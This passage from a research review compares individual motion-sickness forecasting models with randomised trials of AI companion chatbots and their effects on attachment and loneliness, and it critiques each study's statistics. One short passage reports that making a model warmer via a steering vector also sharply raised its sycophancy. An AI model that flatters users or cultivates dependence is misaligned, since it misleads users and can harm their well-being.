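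The model's advantage is that one pair of personal parameters can cover several situations. If a passenger looks up from her phone, the conflict changes, but the way she accumulates it stays the same. Kotian and colleagues fitted one pair to each person's ratings from two or three conditions, such as a car and a simulator, or a car with and without a view of the road.

A gain also depends on how exposure is measured. The median gain was 2 in a dataset where sensors recorded the motion of passengers' heads, but 9 and 18 in two datasets where they recorded the motion of the vehicle. Kotian and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the sensors, although the participants may also have differed in susceptibility. A gain fitted to one measure can't be used with another, so a gain fitted to hours of chatbot use couldn't be used with the number of messages.

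The main objection to the hybrid is that people may differ in how much conflict they generate as well as in how they accumulate it. Irmak, de Winkel and colleagues (2021) found evidence for this in *Individual motion perception parameters and motion sickness frequency sensitivity in fore-aft motion*. They first spun blindfolded people on the end of a robot arm, which creates a feeling of tilt that builds up over several seconds. Participants turned a rod to match what felt vertical, and the researchers used these responses to calculate a time constant for each person's sense of the vertical. In later sessions, they moved the same people forwards and backwards at five frequencies and recorded how sick they became.

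Among the 17 people with both measurements, the correlation between this time constant and average sickness was 0.74, so people whose sense of the vertical adjusted slowly tended to get sicker. The time constant statistically accounts for about half of the variation in sickness. Yet in the hybrid, the time constant belongs to the shared part, where Kotian and colleagues set it at 5 seconds for everyone. In the 2021 experiment, it averaged 9.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 7.2 seconds.

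The sample was small, the motion went in only one direction, and only seven of the 23 participants reached mild nausea. But the correlation with the average MISC rating alone was 0.8, so the result was not an artefact of the combined sickness score.

The same experiment gave weaker evidence that some participants were most sensitive to the slowest motion and others to faster motion, although the group as a whole showed no clear peak. Only one of the two statistical criteria supported these individual patterns. If these patterns are real, the group's frequency response will be wrong for many of its members.

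The fitting procedure counts differences in how much conflict people generate as differences in how they accumulate it, so a passenger who generates unusually strong conflict will appear to have a high gain. This causes little error if her next ride is similar, because the forecast depends on the combined effect of generation and accumulation. It matters when the situation changes, for example if she generates far more conflict than other people only when she can't see the road.

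Kotian and colleagues found such cases. Some participants became very sick when they couldn't see the road but stayed well when they could, and no single pair of parameters could match both records. The researchers accept the objection and suggest fitting at least one more parameter per person, such as how strongly vision affects the conflict. To estimate it, they would need records of each person under several viewing conditions. Otherwise, several sets of parameters could again match equally well.

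## How well a person's parameters predict later sickness

Motion sickness papers sometimes use "prediction" for three different tests. The first measures only how well a model fits the ratings used to set its parameters. The second, a personal forecast, uses one part of a passenger's record to predict another, such as using their sickness on last week's drive to predict their sickness on this week's. The third, a group forecast, predicts how sick a new set of people will become, without distinguishing between them.

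Pooling many people's data can also hide how a model performs on each of them. *Lightweight Cybersickness Detection based on User-Specific Eye and Head Tracking Data* (2026) tests software that detects sickness in virtual reality. The researchers first pooled all users' data, and they acknowledge that the resulting accuracy doesn't show how well the software works for one user. Six users had no sickness anywhere in the data, so a detector that always answered "none" would be right about them every time without using any information about them.

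### The same drive a week later

A person's sickness is easiest to predict when they repeat the same ride. Irmak and colleagues tested this in their slalom study. The car swung from side to side once every five seconds, and cardboard hid the road from the passenger in the back. Passengers gave a MISC rating every 40 seconds. Each session had up to 30 minutes of slalom, a rest until the passenger's rating fell to 2, up to 15 more minutes of slalom and a final rest. The researchers planned three identical sessions for each person, a week apart. Seventeen people took part, and 13 provided usable data from all three sessions.

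Irmak and colleagues fitted a gain and a time constant to each person's second session. They then fed the car's recorded motion from the third session into the model and compared its output with the ratings from that day. They didn't use the first session for this test because people might still have been getting used to the motion.

They measured the error as a percentage:

Error = 100 × Σ|F − A| / Σ(F + A)

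F is the model's rating and A is the passenger's actual rating at the same moment. The percentage understates how far off the model is because F also appears in the denominator. The table converts each error into ratings for a passenger who reports 4, assuming the model is always wrong by the same proportion.

| Where the parameters came from | Average error | Equivalent model rating when the passenger reports 4 |
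|---|---|---|
| The same session (a fit) | 11.4% | 3.2 or 5.0 |
| The same person's previous session | 23.2% | 2.5 or 6.4 |
| Another person's previous session | 46.6% | 1.5 or 11.0 |

Using a person's own parameters instead of someone else's halved the forecast error, but it was still twice the fitting error, even though the person, car and route were the same.

Irmak and colleagues describe the 46.6% as the error of a group-average model, but they obtained it by using each participant's parameters to predict the other participants' sickness. A true average would probably have done better, because it avoids pairing a very susceptible person with a very resistant one. If people differed in only one number, the average squared gap between two random people would be twice that between a person and the group mean. The experiment therefore shows that a person's own history predicts their sickness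 better than a stranger's does, but not how much it improves on a good group forecast.

The forecasts also had the advantage of using the length of the recorded motion, which someone forecasting before the drive wouldn't know. A drive ended early if the passenger reached a rating of 7, so that length partly depended on how sick the person had become.

### Consistency from day to day

Personal forecasts are possible only if susceptibility is fairly stable. The best recent evidence on this comes from *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 24 women rode in an electric car on suburban roads in South Korea for up to 13 half-hour sessions, each on a different day. They watched videos while curtains hid the road. Four sessions featured hard acceleration and nine different patterns of braking.

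The researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. For a single session, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the type of drive and how they summarised the ratings. About three quarters of the variation was between the women, and the rest came from differences between days and driving patterns. When the researchers averaged each woman's scores over all her acceleration or braking sessions, the correlation rose above 0.9.

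A forecaster with data from several earlier drives should therefore do better than one with data from a single drive. Kim and colleagues didn't fit an accumulation model, though, so their result shows that susceptibility is stable but not that a gain and a time constant capture it.

### A different strength of motion

A forecast would be more useful if it also worked when the exposure changed. *Amplitude and Temporal Dynamics of Motion Sickness* reports a test of this. Each of the 17 participants had four sessions, which differed in the strength of the motion. The researchers fitted the model to one, two or three of each participant's sessions and predicted the others.

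Fitting the model to all four sessions gave an average error of 0.90 points on the Misery Scale. Fitting it to one session and predicting the other three gave an average error of 1.15 points, which fell as sessions were added to the fit. The loss of accuracy from fitting only one session is fairly small, which suggests that a person's parameters from a gentle ride can help predict their sickness on a rougher one of the same kind.

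The researchers also compared two versions of the model. One gave each person their own power, the number that controls how strongly sickness responds to the strength of the motion. The other used the group's value of 0.4 for everyone. The version with individual powers matched the known ratings slightly better but predicted the unseen sessions worse, especially when it had only one session to learn from. One session contains only one strength of motion, so it gives little information about how a person would respond to other strengths.

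But the researchers chose 0.4 because it worked best across all the sessions, including those they later treated as unseen, so the true error for new sessions may be somewhat higher than 1.15.

### Forecasting the rest of a ride

The model could also warn a passenger during a ride. To test this, the researchers gave it a person's ratings only until the ratings reached 3 (mild symptoms without nausea), then used it to forecast the rest of the first exposure. The forecasts were off by 0.93 points on average.

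That is a good result for predicting the timing of sickness, but the experiment was a weak test of predicting whether someone would become sick at all. At each of the three stronger settings, about 94% of participants reached a rating of 6 within the hour, so predicting this for everyone would have been wrong for only about one person in 17.

The researchers also considered using a short ride to screen people for later experiments. They would expose each person to the strongest motion until the rating reached 3, which took about eight minutes on average, and then use the model to estimate that person's susceptibility. To check these estimates, they calculated how quickly each person's rating had risen in the first exposure of each session and averaged the four results. They compared the model with a questionnaire about past motion sickness.

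| Information used | Correlation with overall susceptibility | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.79 |
| Model, using ratings up to 2 | 0.15 | −0.36 to 0.59 |
| Model, using ratings up to 3 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |

The correlations come from the experiment, and the ranges come from the usual approximation for a sample of 17. The ranges are wide and overlap, so the experiment can't show that the model is better than the questionnaire.

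The 0.72 is probably also too high, because overall susceptibility was an average over four sessions, including the one that supplied the model's data. Becoming sick quickly in that session raised a person's average. A cleaner test would have compared the model's estimate with the other three sessions only. It could also have included a simpler predictor, the number of minutes a person took to reach 3.

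Even if the 0.72 is right, the model's estimates became informative only after a person's symptoms had progressed from vague (a rating of 2) to clearer. At a rating of 2, the estimates were no better than guesses, and a questionnaire that people can fill in at home did better.

The early failure probably has to do with how little an early record contains. A record that stops at 2 shows little more than when the person moved from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. Many combinations of gain and time constant can match those two steps, as with Ben and Clara.

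### Why sudden escalation is hardest to forecast

The forecasts were worst for people whose sickness accelerated. To separate them from people whose sickness levelled off, the researchers described each record with a simple curve:

MISC = a × t^b

Here t is the time since the motion began. The curve flattens if b is below 1 and steepens if b is above 1. Doubling the time raises the rating by about 41% when b is 0.5 and quadruples it when b is 2. The forecasting error is larger for people with a higher b.

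This weakness didn't appear when the researchers fitted the model to longer records. The model's output always levels off under constant motion, but it can match a steepening record if the fitted final level is so high that the record ends before the curve flattens.

If the record stops at 3, it contains no data that would lead the fitting procedure to such a high level. One participant reached a rating of 4 in less than four minutes and then seemed to settle. The model fitted this pause as the approach to a plateau and forecast little further sickness, but the participant later became much sicker.

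The researchers cut the records off at 6, just before four of the participants retched or vomited, so the fitting data exclude the most sudden changes. The fitting errors therefore leave out the stage that the model is least able to reproduce.

The researchers offer two explanations for the jumps. Some participants may have used a rating of 6 to mean that they couldn't continue, even if the scale's description of mild nausea didn't match how they felt. Or participants may have experienced an "avalanche", in which symptoms reinforce one another. The researchers suggest modeling an avalanche with two stable levels, one below 10 and one at 10. A person could stay near the lower level for some time and then move rapidly to the higher one.

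Knowing in advance who is prone to escalation would help forecasters. In this experiment, 15 of the 17 people had the same type of curve in at least three of their four sessions, compared with about 11 expected if a coin toss had decided the type each time. This suggests that people are consistent, but labeling someone after one or two sessions would be risky.

The type of curve may also depend on the situation. In one of Irmak and colleagues' slalom experiments, a participant had no symptoms with a view of the road, but without it had symptoms that worsened rapidly. Data from only the drive with a view would not have predicted those symptoms.

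### Different vehicles and tasks

Kotian and colleagues fitted their models to people in more varied situations. Their main comparison included 44 people. Twenty-four had travelled in a real car and in a simulator that reproduced the drive. The other 20 had made the same car trip three times, once with a listening task and twice with different tasks that involved looking at a screen. For each person, the researchers looked for one set of parameters that matched all the conditions that person had experienced.

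These are root-mean-square errors, calculated by squaring each miss, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Large misses count for more than in a simple average, so these errors aren't directly comparable with those from the 2022 experiment.

| Number of personal parameters | Error in MISC points |
|---|---|
| None (shared parameters) | 2.06 |
| One | 1.72 or 1.78, depending on which |
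| Two | 1.54 |
| Three | 1.32 |
| Four | 1.32 |
| Five | 1.30 |

All of these are fitting errors, so extra parameters should reduce them even if they have no value for forecasting.

Among the 44 people, using two personal parameters instead of shared ones reduced the error from 2.06 to 1.54, or by a quarter. The paper's conclusion describes this as a 34% improvement, since 2.06 divided by 1.54 is 1.34. The abstract reports that the fit improved by a factor of 1.7, which matches a separate analysis of 16 people from the slalom drives, where the error fell from 1.94 to 1.13.

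Within the group of 44, the improvement was a factor of 1.64 for the people who had used the car and the simulator, so it must have been much smaller for those who had done the three tasks. One likely reason is that the model treated the two screen tasks as identical, although one involved a moving picture and the other a still one, and personal parameters can't make up for a difference in exposure that the model leaves out.

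The shared parameters were also a fairly weak baseline. Kotian and colleagues combined the median gain from their five-parameter fits with standard values for the other parameters. They didn't look for the shared values that would minimize error across the whole group. A better group model would have left less room for individual parameters to improve the predictions.

The paper's most informative result for forecasting is that using a passenger's record from one situation to predict her sickness in another was less accurate than ignoring that record. When the researchers fitted separate parameters to each condition, the error within that condition fell from 1.54 to 1.0. But when they used those parameters to predict the same person's other conditions, the error rose to 2.6, compared with 2.06 for the shared parameters.

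This loss is much larger than the one in the 2022 experiment, where only the strength of the motion changed. The difference suggests that parameters transfer reasonably well to a weaker or stronger version of the same exposure, but poorly to a different kind of exposure. Researchers would need records of more than one kind of use to test this in an AI companion user.

The evidence for using exactly two parameters is also weaker than the paper suggests. The comparison of scores depends on a specially chosen penalty and appears to contain a mistake. Lower scores are better, and the three-parameter version should score lower than the four-parameter versions because it has the same error with fewer parameters. However, the paper gives it a score of 98.2, while the four-parameter versions score about 92.8.

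The paper's own formula gives a score of about 85, which would beat the two-parameter version's 91.2. The doctoral dissertation *Motion Perception and Sickness Modelling and Prediction for Automated Driving and Simulators* (Kotian, 2026) repeats the original scores. Solutions with three or more parameters are unstable, which is still a good reason to prefer two, but the scores don't independently support that choice.

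*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the two-parameter model to predict passengers' sickness in an automated car, but assumes that each passenger's gain and time constant are already known. It therefore doesn't test whether a car could learn them in time to help.

### Predicting a new group

Kotian and colleagues also tested the model on people whose data they hadn't used to fit it. They represented the population with a mixture of three bell-shaped distributions, one for each cluster of susceptibility, rather than with an average passenger. They then simulated 1,000 passengers' ratings on two new drives, drawing each passenger's pair of parameters from this mixture.

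They then compared the results with the ratings of 47 real people. The error in the median rating was 0.65 points on the road and 0.29 on a test track, for an average of 0.47. This is a good out-of-sample forecast, although the real passengers' average rating was only about 2 at the end of each drive, which left less room for large errors.

The 0.47 isn't directly comparable to the much higher 1.54 for individuals, because in a median, one person's unexpectedly high rating can offset another's unexpectedly low one. The simulation also doesn't match any imaginary passenger to a real one, so it gives all 47 people the same range of possible outcomes and can't rank them by risk.

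The model was less successful at predicting how much people's ratings would differ. It underestimated the spread, particularly at the start, when some people quickly reported a rating of 1. Part of the error arose because the model produces fractions while people give whole numbers. Rounding the model's output brought its spread closer to the observed spread.

A later experiment tested the group model in a driving simulator with four motion settings, including one that kept the simulator still and one designed to reduce sensory conflict. *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators* (2025) says it is the first to predict absolute sickness levels for this kind of motion control. The experiment also appears as a chapter in Kotian's dissertation.

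The model correctly predicted that people would feel least sick when the simulator stayed still and second least sick with the conflict-reducing setting. But it mostly overestimated their sickness ratings, and it did not predict that a substantial share of people would finish with no symptoms.

That last error may come from the model's equations. The model omits Oman's original threshold, so any conflict produces some predicted sickness. The power of 0.4 then enlarges small values, turning a level of 0.2 into about 0.5. This may matter little for a group average, but a personal forecast should identify the people who will feel no sickness.

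### Telling new people apart

To predict a person's sickness without data from an earlier ride, forecasters usually use a questionnaire. Kim and colleagues also tried a physical measurement. They spun each woman in a chair in the dark and recorded her eye movements, which continue for some seconds after the chair stops. The vestibular time constant is the time this response takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. It describes the balance system and is separate from the time constants in the accumulation model.

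In the braking sessions, the vestibular time constant distinguished the women who became nauseous at least once from those who never did with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.60 for the questionnaire. In the acceleration sessions, the AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.64, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

The comparison was unfair to the questionnaire because the researchers had invited only women who scored at least 50 on it, slightly above the population average of 45.5. Leaving out low scorers makes a questionnaire look less informative than it would be in the general population.

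The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only 24 women. The 95% confidence interval is 0.76 to 1.00 for the chair test in the braking sessions and 0.36 to 0.84 for the questionnaire. Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested the measurement in men or set a cutoff, so a carmaker couldn't use it to decide which passengers to warn.

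## What studies of companion users show on average

Several teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbot conversations and measured their attachment, loneliness or mood. Some report that chatbots relieve loneliness and others that they worsen it. Much of the disagreement comes from the trials' different comparison groups. A trial in which everyone gets a chatbot can show whether a warm one affects people differently from a cold one, but researchers need a chatbot-free group to tell whether using one does good or harm.

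### A scale for warmth

Kirk and colleagues controlled the dose most precisely. They varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was, meaning how far its replies went towards forming a personal bond with the user.

A language model represents a conversation internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained another such list, called a steering vector, on pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding one. Adding the vector inside Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, makes its replies more personal, with jokes, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. Subtracting it makes them colder and more formal.

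The dose, λ, is the multiple of the vector that the researchers add. They used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model behaves normally. In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the chatbot seemed rose by roughly the same amount with each step in λ.

But λ changes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as warmth. As λ increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trials, the model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. Participants may have been reacting partly to a chatbot that agreed with them more.

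In the main trial, 1,996 of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up had at least one conversation. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a level of λ (about 400 people at each), a topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started reached the final session. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

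### Attachment peaks at moderate warmth

Kirk and colleagues described the relation between λ and each outcome with a curve of up to third order:

Outcome = β₀ + β₁λ + β₂λ² + β₃λ³

For attachment, the linear coefficient (β₁) was positive, while the quadratic (β₂) and cubic (β₃) coefficients were negative. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.5 halves the positive term but shrinks the negative terms to a quarter and an eighth of their size. The positive term therefore dominates at moderate doses, and the negative terms offset more of it at high doses.

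Of the five levels tested, 0.5 produced the most engagement, the most attachment and the strongest wish for AI companionship in future. The true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5, because the nearest other levels tested were 0 and 1.

Attachment was lower at λ = 1 than at 0.5, though a straight line fitted to the four lower levels of λ would have predicted the strongest attachment at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. The motion sickness formulas differ. In the ISO formula, more acceleration always means more vomiting, and in Bos and Bles's model the effect levels off but never reverses.

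Commercial chatbots may already be close to the peak. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to score replies from 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28. The comparison is rough because it uses single replies to test prompts rather than weeks of conversation.

### Four weeks of warm and cold chatbots

Kirk and colleagues estimated the average effect of warmth by comparing the two warm levels with the two cold ones. All outcomes in the table are on scales from 0 to 100.

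| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.4 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

The warm models were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth, because people tired of the warm models and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first.

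Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all conditions, and faster with warmer models. Most of that rise came in the final week. Participants were asked how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and in week four there were no more to come. The increase could reflect attachment that had built up over the month or a reaction to losing the chatbot for good. Asking people who expected to keep using the chatbot would help distinguish between these explanations.

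At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Kirk and colleagues report that people were twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session, but this is a ratio of odds and implies a rise from roughly 28% to 44%. The researchers didn't randomise people between the two trials, so other differences may have contributed.

Talking about emotional matters instead of policy also raised reliance, by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of warmth. Giving the chatbot a memory had little effect on most outcomes, perhaps because people thought warm models remembered them even when the models had no memory.

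### Emotional and social health

Participants also filled in standard health questionnaires before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into an emotional health score, which mainly covered depression, anxiety and well-being, and a social health score, which covered loneliness and social connection.

The warm chatbots had no discernible effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average difference over a month. But everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so this comparison would not show a benefit or harm common to all five versions.

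At the end of the month, people who discussed emotional matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy, a very small gap. If the scores follow bell curves, a random person from the first group would score worse than a random person from the second about 52% of the time.

The gap also doesn't show that emotional conversations worsened people's emotional health. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed policy for a month scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on emotional health, while those who discussed emotions scored about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may do no direct harm but take the place of more beneficial ones. This comparison is again between two trials, and the researchers didn't randomise people between them. The 0.09 also isn't at the centre of the paper's interval for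 it, 0.08 to 0.25, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

Immediately after a conversation, warm models left people's mood about 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale than cold models did, although this advantage shrank over the month. Researchers who measured only mood after each chat would have concluded that warmth was good for people.

### Heavy use and cause

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran another four-week trial, with 981 people. Its nine conditions combined three ways of communicating with ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic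 use.

The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), which combines this trial with an analysis of ChatGPT's usage data, reports a similar pattern. People in the top tenth by usage showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt they socialised less.

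Fang and colleagues randomised only the type of chatbot and conversation. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so the finding about heavy users is observational, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading that can be. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and 200 of 1,000 participants have a lonely month. The lonely participants have more reason to use it, so 60% of them become heavy users, compared with 20% of the others.

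| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Light users | 80 | 640 | 11% |

Heavy users are almost four times as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot had no effect on their loneliness. Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. The adjustment doesn't help if people become lonely in week two and use the chatbot more as a result, because the first questionnaire came before the change.

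Surveys suggest that this kind of selection is common. CRÉDOC (2026), a French research centre that studies living conditions, found that 23% of people under 40 had an AI as a friend, lover or source of psychological support, and that such relationships were associated with distress and loneliness.

Companion users who feel bad may open the app more often, so studying the heaviest users could make companions look more dangerous than they are. Motion sickness has the opposite bias. Passengers who feel ill try to get off the boat, so the people with the longest exposure tend to be resistant, and studying them would make motion look safer than it is.

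None of this rules out harm from heavy use. To measure that harm, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, such as five minutes or an hour a day.

### Following existing companion users

Researchers recruited nearly all the trial participants and told them to chat. Two observational studies followed people who had found a companion on their own.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and tried to survey them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less interaction with other people appeared to explain the link. Surveying the same people twice improves on a single survey because it helps show which change came first.

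The main weakness is that only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results to match. It works only if its model of who returns is right, and the researchers can't check that with the people who dropped out. Of those who returned, 108 had given up chatbots, and the researchers counted their use as zero. The results were similar when the analysis included only the 331 who still used one.

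In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what Replika users wrote on Reddit. They identified 3,451 people who used phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. For comparison, they collected posts by 13,016 people from forums about Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant, and by 17,191 people who didn't post about AI assistants.

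They first matched Replika users with people whose earlier posts suggested a similar likelihood of becoming one. They then calculated a difference in differences:

Effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

For example, if everyone on Reddit wrote more about loneliness in 2024, the subtraction would remove that trend. The results were mixed. Replika users began to express more emotion and grief and to write more about other people, and their posts became more readable. They also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

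The method can't separate Replika's effect from the effect of something else that happens to a user at about the time of joining. Someone who downloads the app after a bereavement would probably write more about grief and loneliness anyway, while a matched person without a bereavement would not. The first forum post may also come long after the first conversation with Replika. And users may write more about loneliness because a supportive forum makes them more willing to discuss it, not because they are lonelier. In 15 interviews, users described both emotional support and a risk of withdrawing from others, which fits the mixed results but doesn't show what caused them.

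### Trials with a chatbot-free group

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants submitted time-stamped screenshots as proof and completed their assigned activity 6.6 days a week on average.

The researchers found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships among the 155 people who finished. But with groups of 78 and 77, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. The result is evidence against a large average effect, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

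The only measure that differed was desire for social connection. Replika users scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale after one and two weeks, but the difference was gone by day 21. The questions asked whether people wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so a higher score could mean that Replika encouraged people to seek company or left them wanting more of it. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared five measures on up to four days each.

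A much larger French trial did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a treatment group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Relative to the control group, the treatment group's loneliness and depressive feelings rose, their life satisfaction fell, and they ate more dinners alone. The trial had 12,365 participants, who enjoyed the conversations but spent less time in person with friends and family, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026).

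A trial of that size can detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect can still be small. The French researchers also changed two things at once, because their treatment group had more personal conversations with AI and probably spent more time using it overall.

A trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, suggests that the second of these could matter by itself. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked the main services. Most participants were not companion users. 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection.

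Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally get from ChatGPT. Their general mood and well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the other group.

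Participants in this trial knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and may have expected to become more sociable as a result. Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the two-week group completing the final survey compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar results.

Of the French and US trials, one added AI use and the other removed it, and both link more AI use to slightly more loneliness. If both results are right, part of the effect may come from people seeing less of each other when a chatbot can answer their questions, rather than from companionship with the AI.

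### Evidence of reduced loneliness

Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that people felt less lonely after talking to a friendly chatbot for 15 minutes. The improvement was about as large as after talking to another person, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*. A chatbot that was helpful but showed no empathy produced a smaller improvement, and a deliberately useless one produced none. People who talked to the friendly version for 15 minutes every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

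These results conflict with the French trial less than they seem to. Someone can feel better after each conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month if the conversations replace evenings with friends. Kirk and colleagues' trial is consistent with this, as it found an early boost to mood but no discernible gain in health after four weeks.

How useful a chatbot looks also depends on what it is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the companion in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube did. But in a University of British Columbia trial of 296 new students, two weeks of daily chats with a supportive chatbot worked no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, according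 to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

That comparison somewhat favoured the human partners because, according to the review, the students who texted each other had briefly met in person first, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The review also describes a six-week trial in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who didn't get it. A product built to support well-being may well have different effects from one built to be a friend.

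PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes another study, which found that talking to Replika can ease loneliness. Osmonbekov mentions a New York programme in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot. That decline alone doesn't show that the chatbot helped, because people who join such a programme when they are lonely often feel better later anyway.

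### Minutes, sessions, topics and warmth

These researchers use "dose" to mean different things, and some vary something that acts as a dose without calling it one. The table shows what each trial changed and how much chatbot time it involved, calculated from the assigned schedule.

| Trial | What differed between groups | Chatbot time |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | 100 to 200 minutes in four weeks |
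| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and type of conversation | At least 140 minutes in four weeks |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | At least 210 minutes in three weeks |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one-week study | Daily chats or none | 105 minutes in one week |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations or usual behaviour | At least 28 conversations of any length |
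| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | At least 195 minutes removed |

The schedules that specify minutes have similar totals of about two to three and a half hours. Yet the average effects on loneliness include a reduction, no detectable change and an increase, so minutes alone can't explain the differences. Other possible explanations are the topic, the chatbot's manner, the timing of the questionnaire and the activity that chatting replaced.

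For motion, the MSDV specifies how much longer a weaker motion must last to have the same effect as a stronger one. No one has found a similar rule for companions. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth but kept the schedule the same, so their data can't show whether 20 minutes with a moderately warm chatbot has the same effect as ten minutes with a warmer one. Fang and colleagues let usage time vary but didn't control it.

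Time spent using AI may not be the right measure. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the benefit of stopping didn't depend on how many minutes a day people had used AI, but it was larger for those with older accounts. They may have built more of their routines around ChatGPT, or they may have differed in other ways from the start.

The trials also cover a narrow range of exposure. In a survey of 404 regular companion users reported in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, 42% logged on a few times a week and 15% every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. Someone who chats for half an hour three times a week spends 78 hours a year chatting, more than 20 times the longest schedule in the table. The ISO formula comes with limits on the length of exposure, and using these trials to predict the effects of a year of companion use would go far beyond the exposure they tested.

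### Who the averages describe

The best-supported average finding is that a warm chatbot produces more attachment than a cold one. It comes from a large, preregistered trial with few dropouts and applies to UK adults who talk to a chatbot for a few minutes each weekday. Two thirds of them hadn't used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, so the finding mostly describes how newcomers respond. The finding that attachment peaks at a λ of 0.5 is less certain to hold for other chatbots, because it comes from one model and one way of making it warmer.

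There is also good evidence that a friendly conversation briefly relieves loneliness, at least among adults who agree to take part in an experiment. For effects that last weeks, the French trial provides the strongest evidence because it was large and had a control group. Its result applies to French adults whom researchers asked to talk to an AI about personal matters. People who seek out such conversations may benefit more or be at greater risk.

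The evidence is weakest for people who already have a companion. The two studies that followed them are observational, and one lost most of its participants. None of the randomised trials recruited people because they were attached to a companion and then changed how much they used it, and none focused on children or younger teenagers.

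## What averages leave unknown about individual users

A warm chatbot could raise average attachment by making everyone slightly more attached or a few people much more attached. To learn more about individuals, Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each participant's ratings changed over the four weeks.

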